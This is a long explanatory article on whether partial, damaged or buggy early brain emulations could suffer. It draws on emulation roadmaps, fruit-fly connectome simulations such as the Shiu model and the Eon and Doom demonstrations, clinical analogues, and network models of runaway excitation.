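# Suffering in partial, damaged or malfunctioning early brain emulations

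## How an early brain emulation could go wrong, and what patients can tell us about it

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, not only its outward behaviour. The usual plan is to scan the structure of a particular brain very finely and run a software copy of what the scan shows. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. The closest existing models copy the nervous systems of worms and fruit flies, and they leave a great deal out.

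If researchers do manage to emulate a mouse or a person, the first copies will probably have missing parts, wrong settings and bugs in the code. People whose brains have missing parts or wrong settings are sometimes in agony, sometimes merely confused, and sometimes, as far as anyone can tell, not feeling anything. A faulty emulation might likewise be in distress, or suffering, which covers any experience that feels bad to the one who has it, such as pain, fear, confusion or misery. Or it might feel nothing, whether its simulated neurons have gone silent or are still firing.

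### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the line between emulation and simulation that the field still uses. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics behind them. In their formal version a brain has a state x(t), which changes under inputs I by a rule f and produces outputs O by a rule g:

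x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F, the rule for how its state changes from one moment to the next, also equals the brain's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulating a person from imitating their writing. A language model trained on someone's diary could write convincingly about a sore knee without containing anything that works like a pain pathway. An emulation of the diarist would complain about the knee because its copy of the pain pathway was active. That is why complaints from an emulation deserve more attention than complaints from a chatbot, and also why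 an emulation might be in pain without complaining.

The strict definition is too demanding, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so the tiniest mismatch eventually makes the emulation diverge from the original. They suggest a weaker test, that the emulation's errors should be smaller than the noise a living brain tolerates. An emulation error, then, is any difference from the original that changes how the emulation works, whether from scanning, reconstruction, parameter choice or software.

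Their roadmap also ranks degrees of success:

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A 3D scan of the whole brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | A database that joins the scan to the parts list |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
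| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill some social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
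| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The emulation counts as a continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom put "partial brain emulations", meaning emulations of subsystems or small volumes, outside this ranking. It is useful to broaden the term slightly to cover emulations of only some regions of a brain, or of a brain without its body or senses. A partial emulation can reproduce the part it covers far more accurately than an error-filled emulation reproduces a whole brain.

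*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* sets levels 6a to 6c aside as too hard to pin down, and says it is not obvious how they relate to levels 4 and 5. This leaves unclear where distress fits. Level 6b requires experience of the same kind as the original's, so a botched copy in constant pain would fail 6b if the original was not in pain. Nobody knows whether an emulation must reach the upper levels to feel anything. A level 3 model could show the electrical activity of an awake brain without resembling any particular person.

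Zanichelli and colleagues call a model whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. By the usual counts, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, less than 1% of them outside the cerebral cortex and cerebellum. A model could therefore leave out the entire brainstem and hypothalamus, which handle much of the body's regulation, and still count as whole-brain.

### Where the errors get in

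Wiring alone does not reveal how neurons behave, so researchers first record the living brain's activity and later tune the emulation to match it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best efforts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, usually at 1 to 30 samples a second, which is too slow to follow the cells' firing. Human recordings come only from clinical settings and cover tiny volumes, so the builders of the first human emulation will have very little data to tune it against.

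Technicians then scan the brain, which destroys it. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres measure around 50 nanometres, and participants in the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap mostly thought that a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres would be enough. Slices warp, images pick up noise and some data goes missing, which may include whole regions. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses, the contact points between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre.

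Software next traces each neuron through the stack of images and marks its synapses to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. Real synapses go missing from the map if the software cuts one neuron in two, and false ones appear if it fuses two neurons. People can correct these errors by hand, but the work is slow. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the proofreading for the first version of one fruit fly connectome at 33 person-years. In a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, software has detected 523 million synapses, and people have so far proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully proofread 104 cells out of roughly 16,000. Better software is quickly reducing the error rates, so tracing errors may be the easiest of the faults to fix.

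Unknown parameters look harder. As Mineault explains, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two cells, but not how much current they pass, how long the signal takes or how readily each cell fires. Electron microscopy shows very little of the molecules these properties depend on. Many modellers therefore begin with the integrate-and-fire neuron, a simplified model cell that sums its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and then guess or fit the rest. Today's fly simulations work this way, and Mineault is confident that they are not conscious. A wrong guess about one synapse probably does no harm, but a systematic error could shift the excitation-inhibition balance, the relation between the inputs that make neurons fire and those that hold them back, across the whole model.

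According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most current models omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine that change how whole circuits respond. Nobody yet knows how much it matters to leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or gap junctions, the direct electrical links between some neurons.

Running the model adds further faults. A computer simulates a brain in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, signals that should arrive one after another arrive together. Hardware can also fail. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse-brain model needs one to two terabytes of memory, while the largest graphics chip they list holds 288 gigabytes, so the model must be spread across at least four to seven chips. If one chip failed, a large piece of the simulated brain could be lost at once. The emulation also needs a substitute for a body. Simulated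 eyes, skin, gut and hormones may be crude or missing, or they may give the brain inputs that no living body would produce.

### Machines that feel their own defects

In his 2003 book *Being No One*, the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger imagined researchers asking for funding to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits for the sake of science. Any decent ethics committee would refuse. Metzinger warned that the first conscious machines could be just like those infants and would have nobody to speak for them. In a passage reprinted in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he added that "they would now also subjectively experience those deficits".

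Metzinger (2013), in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, described how defects in a machine might lead to suffering. Early machines would be half-deaf and half-blind and would move badly. They would need an internal model of their own bodies to coordinate sensing with movement, and if that model were stable, they could feel pain as their own, somewhere in their own body. Metzinger thinks the emotional part of the human self-model rests on the upper brainstem and the hypothalamus, which regulate the body. If a machine's self-model likewise rested on its low-level self-regulation, failures of self-regulation would feel bad. A badly built machine would fail at this often, so it would have many negative emotions, and its builders might not recognise them. He concluded that nobody should create conscious suffering in artificial agents, or even risk it, without good reasons. Metzinger (2021), in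 *Artificial suffering*, proposed a global moratorium, initially until 2050, on research that risks producing artificial consciousness.

The weakest step in the argument that a defective emulation would suffer is the assumption that it would feel its defects. People can lose a great deal of brain function without minding or even noticing, and some who go blind through damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. Metzinger's argument applies only to defects that disturb self-regulation in a creature with a self-model. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness, adopts his view that a conscious system would not suffer if it lacked any one of a self-model, negative valence (states that feel bad) or transparency (roughly, being unable to see its state as a mere representation). *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) adds that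 suffering may follow when a system cannot act on its aversion to the state it is in. That is a reason to worry about running a brain without a body, since it could not move away from whatever caused the aversion.

Metzinger was writing about machines in general, most of which would have to acquire a body model and a capacity for bad feelings somehow. An emulation of a mammal's brain gets both by copying, if the copy includes the right regions. For emulations, whether the mechanisms for suffering would still work despite errors in the copy therefore matters more than whether anyone would build them.

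Anders Sandberg, the roadmap's first author and a former computational neuroscientist, took up the moral side in Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*. He proposed assuming that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. An emulated mouse should get the care due to a mouse, which in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* he said could mean virtual painkillers, or leaving the pain systems out. In the same interview he warned that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes a grim consequence from the 2014 paper. If it is wrong to switch off a brain-damaged human, it may be just as wrong to switch off the emulation, and developers could end up with a large number of "patients" who have no realistic chance of a cure.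 (Some writers also expect emulations to develop mental disorders.)

Chomanski (2022) explains in *Sims and Vulnerability* why such suffering might go on for a long time. Engineering errors could cause it, and the researchers who made those errors may be unable to tell that their creation is conscious, so they would not know there was anything to stop.

Sandberg's assumption is a sensible rule for acting under ignorance, but it is not evidence about what an emulation feels. For damaged emulations, it also leads us to the wrong comparison, with the original person, who may have been perfectly comfortable. A copy missing a fifth of its inhibitory synapses is not much like that person and may feel things that person never felt. People whose brains have gone wrong in a similar way are a better comparison.

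### Three questions for each kind of error

A human condition can serve as a clinical analogue of an emulation error if its cause resembles the error and if patients can report how it feels. For each pairing there are three things to find out:

1. Can this error arise in an emulation?
2. Do patients with the matching condition report distress?
3. Would the circuits that produce the distress still work in the emulation?

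Evidence from patients applies to a damaged emulation only if the damage affects the rest of the network in the same way, though the cause can differ. Simulated neurons have no blood vessels, so an emulation cannot have a stroke, but it can lose the same tissue because a chip fails or a block of data turns out to be unreadable. The surviving neurons would then be cut off from much the same partners.

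Breathlessness shows why we need to ask separately which circuits an emulation includes. A person whose lungs fail feels a desperate hunger for air, partly because carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and sensors in the brainstem respond to it. An emulation has neither lungs nor blood, so no carbon dioxide builds up. If the programmers left out the brainstem, the emulation probably could not feel air hunger at all. If they included it, air hunger would depend on the carbon dioxide level they fed to those sensors. A normal value would mean no air hunger, but a wrong one might cause a feeling of suffocation that never ends, since the emulation could not die of it.

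### Could an emulation feel anything at all?

None of these failures would cause suffering if software cannot feel. Chomanski reports an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that it may not be able to. Consciousness may arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form, and the particular hardware in human heads may be essential. If so, copying the pattern of connections and spikes would not reproduce consciousness.

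Tyler Bancroft, whom Chomanski also cites, argues the other way. He reasons that brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can describe them as precisely as anyone likes, and computers can solve the equations. Since the brain produces consciousness, he concludes that we have to take seriously the possibility that a simulated brain would be conscious. But a computer can calculate what a storm does without making anything wet, so showing that it can calculate what a brain does doesn't show that the simulation would be conscious.

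David Chalmers has a stronger reply, a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour stays the same, as does everything she says and believes about her experience. It would be very odd if her experience faded while she sincerely insisted that it was as vivid as ever. But the argument only works if each chip does exactly the same job, and many parts of an early emulation will not. It therefore gives much less support to the claim that a broken emulation would feel than to the claim that a perfect one would. Patients with brain injuries provide some of the missing evidence, since many of them still feel even though their brains work badly, but their brains, unlike emulations, are still made of biological tissue.

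Mandelbaum's objection also raises the question of how detailed an emulation must be to feel anything. Most participants at the 2007 workshop expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between a model of spiking neurons and one that tracks transmitter concentrations inside cells. If consciousness depends on the pattern of chemical steps, the finer models might feel something while the coarser ones felt nothing. If it depends on real chemistry, no software will ever feel anything, so errors in an emulation could not make it suffer.

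Integrated information theory leads to a similar answer for a different reason. Its originator, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The theory's measure of this is called phi. On this theory, consciousness depends on the machine's physical causal structure, whatever program it runs. In an ordinary computer, each transistor responds to only a few others, and a processor works through the simulated neurons in batches. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have therefore argued that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain.

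If they are right, the type of error makes no difference on ordinary hardware, because no emulation running on it would experience anything. This would not apply to chips whose physical circuits are laid out like neurons, which some engineers want to use for brain models. The theory is also far from established and hard to test. A perfect emulation would describe a toothache in the same words as the person it came from, whether or not it felt pain, so its reports could not count for or against the theory. Metzinger notes more generally that a system with experience and one without might be indistinguishable from outside.

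It is hard to see what would justify being sure of either view, though anyone who is sure need not worry about emulations suffering on ordinary computers. For everyone else, comparisons with patients can show which faults would be likely to hurt if an emulation can feel.

Many of the patients' reports are less reliable because they come from memory. Under the sedative midazolam, a person can wince and answer questions during a medical procedure and afterwards remember nothing. A patient who recalls no distress may have had none, or may have had a great deal and formed no memory of it. People can also remember things they never experienced, when they fill gaps in memory with dreams or with what their relatives told them. The reports are still useful, because some conditions last long enough for patients to describe them as they happen, and for the others researchers can compare what patients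 say later with how they behaved at the time. But a clear memory of distress should count as stronger evidence than the lack of one.

A worse problem is that clinical evidence comes from people who recovered or who never lost the ability to speak. Sandberg told Live Science that philosophers may only learn something when there is a human emulation they can ask whether it is in pain. But the most badly damaged emulations, like the most badly damaged patients, will not be able to answer.

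## What today's fly brain simulations do with missing and wrong parts

People already run whole-brain models at home. Nearly all copy a fruit fly's brain, and most start from the recipe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, Nature, 2024). None is close to an emulation in the strict sense, but they have most of the faults an early emulation would have, and anyone can check what those faults do.

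### One neuron, copied 127,400 times

Shiu and colleagues began with FlyWire, a connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, and gave all 127,400 of its proofread neurons identical settings. Each neuron i has a voltage v and an input g, which adds up the signals that have recently arrived:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Left alone, the voltage sits at its resting value of −52 millivolts. Input pushes it up or down, and the push fades quickly (τ is 5 milliseconds), while the voltage responds more slowly (T is 20 milliseconds). If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the input of every neuron it connects to jumps by

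w = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

Software guesses from microscope images which transmitter each cell releases, and the model uses that guess to set the sign of the cell's connections. Cells that release GABA or glutamate get a minus sign, so they inhibit their targets. All others get a plus sign, including those that release dopamine and serotonin, so the model treats these neuromodulators as ordinary excitation.

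The team fitted only one number, the synaptic weight of 0.275 millivolts. They adjusted it until sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthpart, at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. Every other value came from the connectome or from earlier work on flies. A single synapse has little effect in this model because its input fades before the neuron's voltage can fully respond. A resting neuron needs simultaneous signals through about 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

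### How well it works, and what breaks it

The model works surprisingly well. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, it picked out all ten cell types that earlier experiments had found to respond to sugar. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, though researchers had thought they attracted flies to salt. When the team activated those neurons in live flies with light, the flies became less likely to extend their mouthparts to weak sugar water. The model's behavior clearly depends on the wiring, because when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 when the real strengths were used.

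The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test. That figure is a little inflated, because many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types that tested whether switching on each type would make a fly extend its mouthpart. The model got 101 right, but only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting no effect would have got 92 right. Without the screen, accuracy falls to 84%, which is still impressive for a model with only one fitted number.

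The team then deliberately made every synapse 30% weaker or stronger, turning the sensory input up or down to compensate, and accuracy fell to 85% or 88%. Weakening inhibition by half gave 88%, and strengthening it by half gave 89%. So this model tolerates fairly large mistakes in its settings, as long as the mistakes are uniform and neurons still have the right sign.

A wrong sign (excitation in place of inhibition, or the reverse) does more damage. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and nobody can yet tell which from the images. About 24% of the neurons release it, compared with 14% for GABA, so treating glutamate as excitatory removes most of the inhibition in the model. With that change, false alarms in the mouthpart screen rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes, which flies avoid, no longer suppressed feeding.

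An emulation with the same error might keep eating bitter food. That would not mean the bitterness had stopped bothering it, since the model only shows that the signal no longer reaches the motor neurons. Whether the signal was ever unpleasant is a separate question, and no fly can report on it. The fly models can therefore show which errors arise and which circuits still respond, but not what any of it is like.

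### With no input, nothing happens

Shiu and colleagues state that their model's baseline firing rate is zero. A neuron at its resting voltage with no input stays there forever, because both rates of change in the equations are zero. The experimenters therefore have to inject spikes into chosen sensory cells, and even then few neurons fire. Sugar neurons firing 10 times a second made 45 of the 127,400 neurons fire, and at 200 times a second the number was 455, which is less than half a percent. Each run lasted one simulated second.

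Living brains are always active, whereas the model is silent at rest, and this changes what a missing or wrong part does. In a silent network, inhibition has no activity to reduce. For example, switching on a cell type called Phantom makes a live fly extend its mouthpart, but nothing happens in the model. Phantom inhibits a cell called Scapula, which in turn inhibits a cell that drives feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a living fly Scapula is normally active and holds back feeding until Phantom inhibits it. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

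Most omissions in this model reduce its activity. If a modeller leaves out an excitatory connection, fewer neurons reach the firing threshold. A missing inhibitory neuron matters only where other neurons are already firing. The model also leaves out slow chemical signals, such as those carried by neuropeptides (small signalling proteins). This is probably why it missed the role of Usnea, another feeding cell. When the team disabled a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, and did so only in Usnea, the effect on live flies was the same as silencing the cell.

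The model also omits gap junctions, neurons that signal without spikes, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger. It would therefore simulate a hungry fly and a fed one identically. The lack of internal states matters most for distress, since Metzinger argued that a machine suffers when its self-regulation fails, and this model has no self-regulation.

### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup that wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks around a sandpit, cleans its antennae and eats some banana, next to a display of simulated neurons. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), who runs Eon, announced that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Futurism reported that his cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain".

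The brain is Shiu's model, and Philip Shiu worked on the project. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which appeared two days after the announcement, is much more careful than the posts. The system repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, activate matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for one step. Software reads the activity of a few neurons chosen by hand, including one for walking speed, two for steering, one for grooming and MN9 for eating. It sends these readings to controllers that move the body, which can already produce walking and grooming because engineers trained them to imitate real flies.

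A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon's simulation uses a handful. The company describes the visual activity in its video as "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does. It also concedes that it chose some of the links between brain and body arbitrarily.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* makes the criticism that seems decisive. The simulated body can already walk and groom, so a short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The brain model may be doing something interesting, but you can't tell from watching. The 91% and 95% figures don't measure how well the virtual fly behaves. The 91% matches the share of Shiu's 164 predictions that held up, and those concerned a brain without a body. The 95%, which Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated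 Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* attributes to Eon, is about what the model scored in the mouthpart screen alone.

Eon also made claims about the fly's experience. Andregg first wrote that nobody knew what it was, adding "But we take the possibility seriously", as Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him. He later told The Verge that he and his collaborators think the fly "is conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc.", according to techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026).

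Nothing the company has published supports that. Seeing is an especially bad example, because the fly's vision does little to control its behavior. Tasting only means that contact with virtual sugar makes some simulated neurons fire, as in Shiu's original model. If that is enough for consciousness, Eon's fly is conscious, but so was a program that Shiu's team had been running for one second at a time since before 2024.

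When the fly in the video stops and rubs its antennae, this is no evidence of distress, even though the fly looks bothered. The rubbing comes from a trained controller that a hand-picked signal switches on. Limping or squealing by a virtual mouse would also be no evidence of distress if engineers had trained its body to do those things.

### A fly plays Doom

On 3 September 2026, Google, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and other partners announced a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) reports that it contains 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. Unlike FlyWire, the map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals from the eyes to the cells that move the legs.

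Within three days, the software engineer Alex Wormuth had connected it to Doom, the 1993 shooting game. His program turns each frame of the game into input for 3,335 brightness-sensing and 811 colour-sensing neurons, and turns the resulting activity into turning, walking and shooting. When the character gets hurt, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine neurons called PPL101. In living flies, cells of this group help the animal learn to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock. Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that the pulse alters the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the simulated fly's memory centre. This goes beyond Shiu's model, where dopamine only excites other neurons.

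Articles differ on whether the pulse is a punishment. Wormuth, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, says "Damage triggers a stimulus to two PPL101 dopamine cells as reinforcement." Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes it as rewarding survival and punishing mistakes. A New York Times story in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) says the dopamine arrives when the fly kills an enemy, to encourage it to kill again. The program only changes some connection strengths, and it is not clear that the learning works. Wormuth says there is no evidence yet that the model survives longer with practice, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), the fly was still dying after thousands of rounds.

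Other people had the simulated fly walk into walls in Super Mario 64 and fly around in Minecraft, where attacks become one of its inputs. Wormuth gave another copy 100 dollars to trade bitcoin. Profits activated fifteen "reward" neurons, and losses activated two that respond to unpleasant things. After a day, it was up a dollar. Geekweek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty* mentions a developer who added a fear mechanism.

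### Is anyone tormenting a fly?

Some people found all this upsetting. Mineault describes a Reddit user who thought the virtual fly was being tortured, and Qubit reports that somebody felt sorry enough for the flies to build them a heaven, with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the technology writer Matt Webb (2026) doubts that the simulated fly is sentient, but he still felt queasy. He thinks the connectome deserves some respect because it came from a living animal, and because there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. He also asks what people who get used to treating a fly's brain as a toy will do with a cat's. He doesn't want anyone to stop this work. His argument doesn't depend on the fly feeling anything, so proof that it feels nothing wouldn't refute it, though the idea that sentient software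 will descend from a fly connectome is, as he admits, highly speculative.

Mineault responds to the alarm by saying that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is very likely right about today's models, but there are different kinds of reasons for thinking so, and some of them will eventually stop applying.

The main gap is everything about synapses and cells that a connectome leaves unknown. Mineault says that with all of those values one could simulate neurons mechanically, so any argument based on such gaps gets weaker with every improvement. The male fly map has already filled one gap by including the nerve cord. The argument should last longer for mice than for flies, because fly brains are wired much alike and their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas a mammal's cortex depends far more on learning.

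He also points out that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find show less than they appear to. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single song and hardly used its eyes. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program, rather than the connectome, was mainly responsible for the performance. These flaws are a good reason not to treat the games as evidence of a mind, but a poor reason to rule out suffering, because whether a network can play a game has little to do with whether it suffers. As engineering improves, this reason for ruling out suffering will disappear too.

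Qubit and Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* argue that a connectome is a map and not a living brain. The Al Bayan column compares it to a metro map, which can't tell you who is on the train. That is true of the file people download, but less true once somebody runs it, because the simulation then has activity, even if the timing of that activity is made up.

None of these arguments is about flies. The evidence doesn't make it safe to assume that flies are too simple to feel anything. Researchers at UC San Diego reported in 2022 that living fruit flies show attention, working memory and abilities resembling conscious awareness. Cosmos' *Insect consciousness* describes experiments in which a fly watches patterns on a screen while an electrode records pulses in its brain when something unusual appears. Neither result shows that flies suffer. If they don't, a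 perfect copy of a fly presumably wouldn't either, but that would be no reassurance about a damaged copy of a mouse.

Adding detail to a simulation would not settle the general doubt about whether software can feel. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, for instance, told Wright that inferring experience from a simulation of a conscious system is "a category error". This doubt doesn't depend on the state of fly models in 2026, and people who don't share it need another reason not to worry that the models suffer.

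Mineault could have made the better argument that in Shiu's model, no neurons fire between experiments and almost all stay silent during them. Unfortunately, this silence is also the easiest thing to change. A modeller could create spontaneous activity by adding a small random input to every neuron with a few lines of code. They would have good reasons to, since cells like Phantom might then work properly. Inhibition would start to matter throughout the brain. Halving it lowered the silent model's accuracy by three points, but in a network that is already firing, the same mistake could set off the runaway excitation that causes seizures.

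## Seizures and runaway excitation

A seizure is a spell of excessive or synchronised firing in the brain. Most neurons in the cortex excite their neighbours, and without inhibitory neurons they would drive each other to ever higher firing rates. An emulation whose errors weaken inhibition could have something like a seizure without any of the usual human causes, such as a tumour or a scar. Epilepsy is an unusually good clinical analogue for this because about 50 million people have it, and many of them stay aware during their seizures and can describe them.

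### How missing synapses can set off a network

Brunel (2000), in *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons*, worked out when a network of this kind runs away. His model consists of integrate-and-fire neurons with random connections. Four-fifths of the neurons are excitatory and one-fifth inhibitory, which is roughly the mix in the cortex. Each neuron has C_E excitatory synapses from inside the network and γC_E inhibitory ones, and it also receives random spikes from outside. An excitatory spike raises its voltage by J, and an inhibitory spike lowers it by gJ. If all the neurons fire ν times a second, the average push that each one gets from the rest of the network is

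μ = C_E × J × τ × ν × (1 − γg)

where τ, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly a neuron's voltage decays. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the sign depends on 1 − γg. Brunel sets γ to 0.25, since there are four excitatory synapses for every inhibitory one. Excitation and inhibition then cancel if each inhibitory spike is four times as strong as an excitatory one (g = 4). Above 4, the network damps its own activity. Below 4, firing feeds on itself until the neurons cannot fire any faster.

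Suppose that in the original brain g is 5, and that the scan misses 30% of one kind of synapse or of both:

| Network | Recurrent drive | Approximate firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 5 spikes a second |
| 30% of inhibitory synapses missed | 1 − 0.875 = +0.125 | 450 spikes a second |
| 30% of excitatory synapses missed | 0.7 − 1.25 = −0.55 | 2 spikes a second |
| 30% of both missed | 0.7 − 0.875 = −0.175 | 7 spikes a second |

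Where excitatory synapses are missing, the drive in the table is still relative to their original number, so 0.7 units of excitation are set against 1.25 units of inhibition. The firing rates come from Brunel's approximate formulas for neurons with 4,000 excitatory synapses each, assuming the outside input is intact and twice as strong as a lone neuron would need to fire. Neurons in the model can fire at most 500 times a second, because a neuron cannot fire again for 2 milliseconds after a spike.

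The number of synapses a scan misses matters less than which ones it misses. Losing 30% of all synapses barely changes the network, while losing 30% of the inhibitory ones makes it fire ninety times faster. At g = 5, runaway excitation begins once the scan has missed a fifth of the inhibitory synapses and none of the excitatory ones. That threshold would be about 11% at g = 4.5 and 50% at g = 8. Mistaking an inhibitory synapse for an equally strong excitatory one has twice the effect of missing it, so at g = 5 it would take only 10%. This kind of error removed most of the inhibition from the fly model when Shiu's team treated glutamate as excitatory.

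It is unclear whether a scan of a mammal's brain would miss more excitatory or inhibitory synapses. Under an electron microscope, an excitatory synapse usually has a thick dark band on its receiving side. The band on an inhibitory synapse is much thinner, so detection software can miss it more easily, which would push the emulation towards seizures. But most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny knobs attached to a neuron's branches by a thin neck. Tracing software often loses the neck, leaving no way to know which neuron the synapse belongs to, and losing too many spines would push the emulation towards silence.

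Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, worry that missing synapses could erase memories, making the emulation seem amnesic. That could happen, but an emulation that had lost too much inhibition would develop runaway excitation long before anyone could test its memory.

Brunel tested his theory by simulating 12,500 neurons. With g at 5, individual cells fired irregularly about 38 times a second and the network had no strong overall rhythm. With g at 3 and the same outside input, nearly all the cells fired together, fast and regularly. (The network that lost 30% of its inhibitory synapses behaves as if g were 3.5.) In his analysis, even a small spread in signal delays abolishes this synchrony and leaves neurons firing fast and regularly but out of step. Signal delays vary widely in a real brain, so a runaway emulation might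 not show the rhythmic waves that doctors look for in a seizure.

An emulation with too little inhibition might look healthy at first. When outside input is weak, the network has two stable states, one almost silent and one near maximum firing, and it can stay in the quiet state until something pushes it into the other. Builders who tested their emulation in a dark, silent virtual room could easily miss the problem.

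Most human seizures end on their own within a couple of minutes, partly because rapid firing changes the chemistry around the neurons in ways that quieten them. Brunel's model leaves out this chemistry, so once the network settles into fast firing, it stays there as long as the input and settings don't change. Living neurons also don't sustain the 450 spikes a second seen in the model. The model is therefore good evidence about which errors cause runaway firing, but poor evidence about what that firing would look like in a more detailed emulation. Such an emulation could well reproduce the synapses that start a seizure without the chemistry that helps end it.

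### Small settings with large effects

The same tipping point appears in a much more detailed model. In 2015 Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published a simulation of a block of rat cortex with about 31,000 realistically shaped neurons and 36 million synapses. The team varied the calcium in the simulated fluid around the cells, because calcium controls how readily synapses release transmitter. At 2 millimolar, a usual level in experiments on brain slices, the neurons fired together in slow bursts. At 1 millimolar, close to the level in a living brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly and out of sync. The team then recorded from real slices of cortex at high and low calcium and saw the same change.

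Near the transition, lowering calcium by about 0.15 millimolar sharply reduced the correlation between neurons. Excitatory synapses depend on calcium more steeply than inhibitory ones do, so lowering it from 2 to 1.3 millimolar shifted the balance towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. In the bursting state, a single spike in each of four incoming fibres set off an all-or-nothing wave that sped up as it crossed the tissue. Under conditions closer to those in living tissue, a stronger stimulus produced a stronger response, and the response stayed local. Silencing basket cells, which inhibit other neurons at their cell bodies, pushed the model towards synchrony more than silencing any other inhibitory type. A scan that missed mainly basket-cell synapses might therefore do more harm than the total number of missed synapses suggests.

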